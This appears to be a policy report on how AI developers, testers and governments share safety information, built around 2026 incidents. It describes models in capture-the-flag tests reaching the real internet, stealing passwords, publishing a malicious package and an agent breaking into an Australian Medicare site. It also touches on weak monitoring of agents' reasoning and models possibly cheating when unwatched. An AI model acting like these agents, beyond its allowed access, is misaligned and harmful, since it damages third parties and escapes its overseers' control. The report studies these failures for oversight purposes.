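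*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies on catastrophic risk that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

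Given this last figure, secrecy seems to be only part of the problem. The policies are public, so any developer could have adopted its rivals' best ideas without a confidential agreement. Some of what developers do borrow may even make them less careful. Stelling and colleagues noted that several companies measure the risk from their own models relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

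The researchers acknowledged that they had assessed companies' promises rather than their actions, and that the scoring involved judgement. They also used a benchmark that one of them had helped to develop, and a developer might reasonably dispute whether a young industry should meet it. Even so, most of the policies scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. Companies that search only for dangers on an agreed list may not recognise other dangers as worth reporting to a rival.

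### One faulty test at four companies

In the summer of 2026, four developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. All four had used the same outside firm, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that builds simulated networks for models to attack. The tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems to retrieve hidden information. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected by mistake.

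In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site, and it took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

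Anthropic did not notice the three incidents when they happened. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began to look only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the incidents the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular, which had also been unaware of the problem.

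OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar break-in by OpenAI's models, and mentioned related incidents at other developers. A spokesman told Griffin and Metz that Meta also learned from Irregular, but he gave no date (*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google said it heard from Irregular in late July (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*).

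| Organisation | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 24 July | 30 July |
| Irregular | From Anthropic, 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, apparently in late July | 5 August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reported that all the incidents took place in May and that Irregular had informed all four developers. Anthropic instead dated its earliest incidents to April and said it had informed Irregular. Anthropic's account is more detailed, and OpenAI's dates fit it.

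A warning reached all four companies, and it spread quickly once Anthropic had found the problem, but it came through a public announcement and a shared supplier. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers both attacks on computers and autonomous behaviour, yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned the Forum when describing how it learned of the problem. Anthropic wrote that the Hugging Face attack had happened during a test called CyberGym, whereas OpenAI's later technical report named ExploitGym. Anthropic may have relied on incomplete public information that a phone call could have corrected.

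An earlier warning might have helped more. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that it had seen agents on the internet, they could have checked their own tests two months sooner. But the news had probably not even reached OpenAI's own security staff, so nobody was in a good position to pass it on to a rival.

A warning from one developer can help others find problems they would probably miss on their own. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* put the rate of break-ins at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is 1 in 20,000, and four developers each read 1,000 of their own test records. Each has about a 5 percent chance of finding a break-in, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent. If that company tells the others what it found, all four can search for it directly.

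### What the evaluator could see

Irregular was the only organisation that dealt with all four developers, so once it knew about the fault, it could see the whole pattern. But the developers were also its customers. The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any developers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had already told every affected developer by then, which must have included Google.

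When Irregular published its findings in mid-August, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, and said it had seen no need for a public statement because its models had done no damage (Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian). It also said it had notified the authorities and made sure the three companies concerned knew (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*).

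Irregular also wrote that the problem came from a single test scenario, although Anthropic had described three. A critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Other developers that run similar tests without Irregular had to rely on these public accounts to work out whether they might have the same fault.

Constantin reasonably argued that one supplier's mistake is much less alarming than four companies independently losing control of their models. The public could not fully appreciate this until September because the companies disclosed their incidents one at a time. Withholding information can therefore make a danger look larger as well as smaller.

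The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests several companies' models. In late July it found that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of an exercise. OpenAI's model had reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left exposed online. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity.

### Why a company might keep quiet

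The Frontier Model Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or helping their competitors. These obstacles are real, though the Forum has an interest in making this argument because its members would benefit from lighter obligations.

American competition law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that tells another how its model got round a safeguard is unlikely to harm competition. Discussing when they plan to release their models, or promising each other to delay, would be riskier. But a serious warning may lead to that conversation. If a company discovers that a training method produces dangerous models, its rivals will want to know whether it plans to stop using the method. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, which would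 require much more coordination than exchanging jailbreaks.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could demand to see information that companies had volunteered to the government. The federal competition agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

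Trade secrets cause a different problem, because the most useful explanation of why a model misbehaved may be a description of how its developer trained it. Even if a confidentiality agreement preserves a secret's legal protection, the competitor who receives it may still benefit from it. A company can share the symptom and leave out the cause, much as an intelligence agency uses a tear line to share a finding without revealing its source. Other developers will then know what to look for, but may not know whether their own training methods carry the same risk.

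Liability is a particular worry after a model breaks into someone's computer. If the developer writes to a rival explaining how it happened, the message is a written admission that the victim's lawyers may later obtain. The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action or whether police had contacted the companies, and none answered.

Companies also care about how they compare with rivals. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings and urged other developers to review their own tests. In the same post, it listed ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. The differences were relevant, but a company has less reason to disclose incidents if it expects rivals to make such comparisons.

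### The example of cybersecurity

Banks, electricity companies and other industries have shared warnings about hackers for decades through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). In 1998, President Clinton encouraged industries to set them up, and the financial industry opened one the following year. Members pass on technical clues, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, and the center can circulate them without naming the attacked company.

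The law has dealt with some of the obstacles that AI developers complain about. In 2014 the federal competition agencies said properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The next year Congress passed a law protecting companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats in the approved way.

Legal protection did not guarantee that useful information would be shared. The 2015 law also required the Department of Homeland Security to run an automated system for exchanging clues about attacks. In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of clues shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important contributor stopped taking part. This was a government system, so its decline is only indirect evidence about the industry's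 ISACs. Their effect is also hard to measure, because a prevented attack may leave no trace and the companies that join may already be better defended. Meserole recommended building on these centers but offered no evidence of what they had achieved.

The comparison works best for jailbreaks, attempted thefts and distillation, where developers face a common enemy. It works less well when the danger comes from a developer's own model. A developer that reports a break-in by its agents is disclosing its own failure, which a bank doesn't do when it reports a hacker's address.

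Aviation is a closer parallel. Since 1976 American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations when staff report them promptly. The Forum has said that near misses and other early warnings belong in voluntary channels like its own. It can keep them confidential among its members, but a private agreement cannot protect a company from regulators or from the people whose computers its models broke into.

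## What do AI developers tell governments?

Governments learn about the dangers of AI models mainly from developers, who voluntarily let government testers examine some models before release and must report certain accidents under laws in California and the European Union. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes between a continuing exchange of safety information and a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither arrangement led OpenAI to promptly tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website in June 2026.

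### What government testers see

The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can stop a launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American center's predecessor in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of it can happen in classified settings.

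This gives the government a good view of what a model can do, but not necessarily of what has happened inside the company. A tester who has a model for a few weeks will not see the alerts the developer's security staff received during training. NIST mentions information sharing only in general terms.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers for access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks for the order to cover them, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains. The order promises to protect developers' secrets. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasised that it does not let the government block a launch. Access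 shortly before release would not have helped much with the attack on Hugging Face, which mostly involved an internal research model.

Testers can publish some of what they find. The British and American institutes issued joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024. Before publishing, the British institute normally shares its findings with the developer and removes sensitive details. It can also pass on some warnings, as when it told OpenAI about the access token that OpenAI's model had reused. It is less clear what American testers may tell other companies. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

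The American center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's preferred term for AI. In November, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported that the center had stopped publishing its safety assessments, had no permanent director and was reporting informally to the White House. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' stories, so some details may be inaccurate. The center has still contributed to some outside work. It helped write guidance on incidents in October, and the company Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with it (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

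### The promises of September 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who stayed for months could learn much more than METR's investigators did in six days at OpenAI, and might hear about something like the message board in late May while there was still time to act. But these evaluators would come from third parties rather than the government, and their contracts would determine whether they could warn a regulator or another developer without the company's consent.

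On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is supposed to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

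The internal team and the auditor both report to the board committee. This could help with vertical stovepiping, since directors would hear directly from people who had examined the controls. It does much less for the government, which is not listed as a recipient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore each examine one company and measure different things.

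### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists four of the main requirements: a published safety framework, a report with each new model, assessments of catastrophic risk sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports of "critical safety incidents" to the same office. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally, so they are more useful in a case like Hugging Face than a test before release.

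New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar definition of a reportable incident but a shorter deadline. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused to.

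| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights; the code gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own deadline |
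| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
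| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. The two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring might have qualified, depending on their jobs and on whether the danger was serious enough. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

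Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits of developers. An auditor could discover that a company had failed to report an accident, but probably only months later, so audits are better for checking companies' reporting than for warning anyone.

The American definitions are narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the most serious known case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

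OpenAI has since asked California to expand SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The proposal is sensible, but monitoring helps other people only if the developer must also tell them what it finds.

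Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards by early October. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tested its models, he relied on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found.

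The European rules may reach further. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents might not be. One difficulty is that the act mostly regulates models already on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing that comes before. According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the AI Office has nonetheless demanded details of test incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

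### The Medicare case

During a test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, on 18 June 2026 (the early morning of 19 June in Australia). It read program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

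OpenAI's staff discovered the breach in August, while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* says the security team had recorded it by 12 August. Time zones may explain the difference. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for members of the public to report security flaws.

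Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had since learned that it is better to send a partial warning (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI could have told the agency in August which website to look at and sent the rest later, though careful checking has some value, because wrongly blaming its own model could waste a victim's time.

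The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, from which Information Age reconstructed what happened:

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | OpenAI's email arrives at 2.42am, and nobody notices it |
| 11 | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds it in a daily check |
| 15 | The team confirms the flaw, rates the incident "low" in impact, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the site offline |
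| 17 | The office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, gets a briefing |
| 19 | Gallagher's office tells the prime minister's office, and the AI Safety Institute learns of the breach |

The rating was reasonable for an ordinary security flaw, since the agent had apparently taken no personal information. But an AI researcher would have cared more that an agent with a research task had broken into a government computer without anyone telling it to. Staff at the AI Safety Institute were the most likely to notice this. When Gallagher's office asked on 19 September whether anyone had involved the institute, the agency's security chief answered that his team had concentrated on the cyber incident, and offered to contact the institute the following week. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake in July, when they repaired a server and restarted the tests.

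Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. His complaint was fair, and his government acted much faster than OpenAI, but its AI specialists did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

### Would any of these rules have brought earlier notice?

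OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days after the breach, which it didn't know about for about the first 54 days. The deadlines in all three laws start only when a company learns of an incident, so the laws could have shortened only the remaining 30 days or so. Better monitoring might have shortened the time before OpenAI found out.

If the breach had counted as a reportable incident, a discovery on 11 August would have required a report by 14 August under New York's rule, 16 August under the European code and 26 August under California's law, all well before 10 September. But the breach almost certainly did not meet California's definition, because it injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent had deceived OpenAI. It would have fallen outside New York's law for the same reasons, and that law was not yet in force.

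The European code is the most likely to have required a report, since it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But OpenAI could have argued that reading some program files was not serious, or that the act did not cover the model. A report under any of the three sets of rules would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, who might not have passed it on to Canberra.

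Existing data breach laws would not have filled the gap. They mostly require the organisation that suffers the breach to report it, and are less clear about the agent's developer, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Services Australia could not report this breach because it had not noticed it, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found it without OpenAI's email.

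American guidance from October fits the case much better. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, whether or not anyone is hurt. They also defined a near-miss, and asked developers to report both voluntarily to CAISSI and an NSA center. Developers were also asked to notify everyone whose systems an agent had compromised. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects courts and insurers to start using these practices as a benchmark, but for now a developer can ignore them. The article's summary of the guidance mentions no deadline for telling victims.

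Some people worry that stricter rules would make companies hide their mistakes. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, made this argument in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). The article was partly about the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require incident reports and independent audits. Australia's response gives the worry some support, since OpenAI's admission led officials there to consider whether the company had committed a crime. But OpenAI waited a month even though it had no special reporting law to fear. A rule could also punish companies for reporting late while limiting how prosecutors use prompt reports. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome them.

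### Does anyone combine the reports?

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Each knows about its own case and perhaps others in the news, but OpenAI holds most of the records. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office counted 80 known incidents when it sued OpenAI, but said it could not judge the full scale of the problem because the company had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has shared information with the office constructively.

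Separate regulators could miss a rise in incidents if they don't share reports. Suppose five regulators each average one report a month of an AI agent breaking into a computer, and in one month each receives three. Chance alone would give each regulator a month like that about once a year, so none would have much reason for alarm. An office that received every report would count 15 when it expected 5, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,400 months.

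However, the office would have to recognise duplicates. A developer might report the same break-in to California, New York and the EU, and the three reports could look like three incidents, much as the many reports from Curveball, a single source, looked like strong evidence. The regulators would also need a common definition of an incident. Under the current definitions, a developer might have to report an incident to the EU but not to California.

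Several bodies could do part of this work:

- **CAISSI** already tests models from several companies, works with other agencies and invites incident reports. It is probably the best placed in the United States, but the reports are voluntary, its budget is only $10 million a year and it lacks a permanent head.
- **The EU's AI Office** can demand information from every developer that the act covers and fine those that refuse. Its view of tests on models that never reach the European market is less certain.
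- **California's Office of Emergency Services** can pass reports to federal and state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. A yearly summary is useful for spotting trends but too slow for a warning.
- **The Super Intelligence Force**, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, coordinates federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, but nobody has made it a recipient of incident reports.

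An international network of government institutes has existed since November 2024. Its members include Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods. The tests help the institutes understand each other's results, but developers do not have to send the network anything. Australia's member institute did not learn of the Medicare breach until nine days after the email, and before then no member had received a warning to pass on.

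The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It could help one government quickly explain to the other that an attack came from a runaway agent and not from its military. But the US government can share only what it knows, and no federal AI law requires American developers to report such an incident to it.

Reports to separate regulators could easily recreate the information-sharing problem that American agencies had in 2001. It would be harder to fix this time, because the CIA, the FBI and the NSA all belonged to one government, and Congress could eventually order them to share. No single legislature can give that order to all the regulators in California, the European Union, Australia and China. These governments could still agree on a common reporting form, one reference number for each incident and a duty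 for developers to tell victims directly. That duty would have got OpenAI's news to Services Australia in August without any regulator forwarding it.

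## Which lessons carry over from intelligence agencies to AI developers?

People who want AI developers to learn from 9/11 are arguing by analogy. They assume that evidence of danger is scattered among many people and organisations that benefit from keeping it to themselves, that pooling it would reveal a danger none of them can see alone, and that someone would then act. Some of these assumptions fit AI developers better than they fit the American agencies of 2001, and others fit worse.

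### Is the evidence scattered?

At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, one group had seen the agents' message board and another presumably knew that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, treats such divided knowledge as a general problem and warns that an audit of a single component can give a misleading picture of the whole company. It recommends that auditors examine the models and their safeguards, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. An auditor who saw only test results, for instance, might not realise that most of the company's computers were running a newer model that nobody had tested.

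The best objection is that AI companies have few secrets that matter for safety, so outsiders already have most of what they need. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that models anyone can download are not far behind the companies' own, and that none of the publicly known changes to the design of language models since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, is important for understanding alignment.

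This may be right about the general science, but no one could have learned from a downloadable model that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May. Design secrets may also be starting to matter. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says a press article claimed in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. If the claim is true, that fact is both a trade secret and a safety finding.

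### Do its holders gain by withholding it?

AI companies leave much of their safety research unpublished because writing it up takes time and many results are small advances. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that these reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work, but argues that companies may also practise "safety hoarding", delaying important findings to protect their public image or avoid regulation. Other teams then repeat the work or build stronger models without the withheld safety techniques.

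An AI developer has a stronger motive to withhold evidence that its own model is dangerous than the CIA had to withhold what it knew about Mihdhar. Such evidence can prevent a launch, while Mihdhar's visa did not reflect badly on the CIA when the agency first learned of it. The Curveball case is a closer parallel, because the CIA's analysts were defending a judgment they had already made.

On the other hand, many people at AI companies want to share what they know. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Safety researchers also build their reputations partly by publishing. But the company decides what they may share and can punish them if it thinks they have shared too much.

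On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

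OpenAI answered that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information that went beyond what the letter described, and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It did not say what the researchers had disclosed. According to The Free Press Journal, the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages. All three deny breaking any rules. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin suspected a pretext because each researcher reported a different reason for being fired, though the three also had different jobs.

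Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both sides could be partly right, since one message can contain both a warning and a trade secret. Either way, colleagues who saw the three lose their jobs have a new reason to hesitate before calling METR. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Staff apparently risked less by criticising the company in public than by discussing details with an outsider.

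### Would pooling reveal anything?

Sharing evidence between teams may not help AI developers if nobody knows how to interpret it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo compares AI development with rocketry. Engineers can calculate a flight path from known laws of physics, but AI researchers have no laws that predict what goals a model will acquire in training. They also cannot reliably measure its goals afterwards, and the model might hide them. Combining inconclusive tests from ten teams could still leave developers unsure what a model's goals are.

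Developers can record many useful facts about a test without a theory of the model's goals, such as whether monitoring was on. They can also label every result with the exact version of the model, which links findings more reliably than the names of terrorist suspects did, since those were spelled in different ways. Developers can also repeat an experiment, whereas the CIA had only one chance to observe the al-Qaeda meeting in Kuala Lumpur. If one team suspects that a model cheats when unwatched, another can run the same test thousands of times. Even when pooled evidence does not settle whether a model is dangerous, it can help developers decide what to test next.

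### Would anyone act?

The analogy with intelligence agencies is weakest here. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some staff were urging executives to pause. But the companies were planning to sell shares to the public, feared that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and had Chinese competitors close behind. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company could risk slowing down alone.

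AI workers mostly shared general alarm, so a failure to share information may still be part of the problem, even though the danger was common knowledge and the main failure seems to be one of deciding. In the summer of 2001, senior officials also knew that al-Qaeda wanted to attack, but they didn't know that Mihdhar had entered the country. Similarly, people at four companies can agree that AI might kill everyone without any of them knowing what happened last week in another team's training run. The public may hear a weaker version of even the general alarm. Coxon claimed that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

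Specific warnings can also fail, as the two OpenAI employees found when they complained about poor monitoring. A company could have all the evidence and still go ahead with a launch. Suppose a delay would cost it $1 billion, and an accident would cost it $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $100 billion. The company gains from delaying only if the chance of an accident is above 20 percent, while society gains if the chance is above 1 percent. If pooling the evidence raises the estimate from 2 percent to 10 percent, the company will still launch. It would delay if the courts could make it pay more than $10 billion.

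OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, although both were reportedly still working on more powerful models (Fortune). David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency before he resigned, argued that the company fixes problems only after they emerge (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). The pauses fit his description, since they followed break-ins. There is much less evidence that a developer would pause training over a worrying result that had not yet harmed anyone.

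Unlike the CIA and the FBI, OpenAI, Google and their Chinese rivals have no common superior, and even within the United States, who could stop a developer is unsettled. Wiblin described a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which only the commerce secretary could seek an order halting a model's training. The order could come from only one court, in Washington, and would expire after 45 days. The government would have to show an imminent risk and explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe.

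Wiblin wanted states to be able to seek such orders too, though he understood why Anthropic, which had fought with the Trump administration, did not want to give federal officials wide discretion. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. A standard of proof this high would also make information sharing more important, because the company would hold much of the evidence the government needed to stop it.

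### The case for compartments

Pooling evidence more widely would give spies and thieves more places to find it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The developer could not recall the copies. The most tempting targets may be models that only the developer's staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that these may be more capable than anything on sale.

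Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Training methods are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and researchers' heads, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the think tank RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). Some of the most valuable methods could leak in an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a rival one model, but a stolen method could improve every model it builds, if it has the computers and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Chinese developers have a particular reason to want better methods, because American export controls have left China with what CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls a large and growing deficit in computing power.

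*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two leading developers have already had research stolen, and that there are probably more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) claimed that no company could yet be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a malicious insider. Outside testers add some risk too, because those who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026)).

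Some safety findings are dangerous in themselves. A detailed report on how a model helped plan a biological weapon, or found a way into a power company's network, might help someone else do the same. According to the RAND study, cheap techniques for improving a finished model could also let a small group make a publicly available one more dangerous.

At AI developers, as in intelligence agencies, compartments limit what an employee recruited as a spy can betray. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting methods, and describe five levels of security. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, each compartment has a codeword, a confidentiality agreement and monitored transfers. At the fifth, staff work in separate buildings and cannot discuss their work elsewhere.

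The study does not recommend that any company adopt the strictest level. Its ratings are the judgments of 20 experts, not a count of thefts prevented, and the experts disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the cost. Even OpenAI's milder restrictions frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Compartments also do little to prevent distillation, which requires only a public model's answers.

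### The case against them

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about advanced AI would make companies race harder. He changed his mind because he now believes they are racing anyway. He predicts that companies will confine their most powerful systems to a few internal teams. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the systems are safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which worries to take seriously. Secrecy may also shut out overseers without stopping rivals. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

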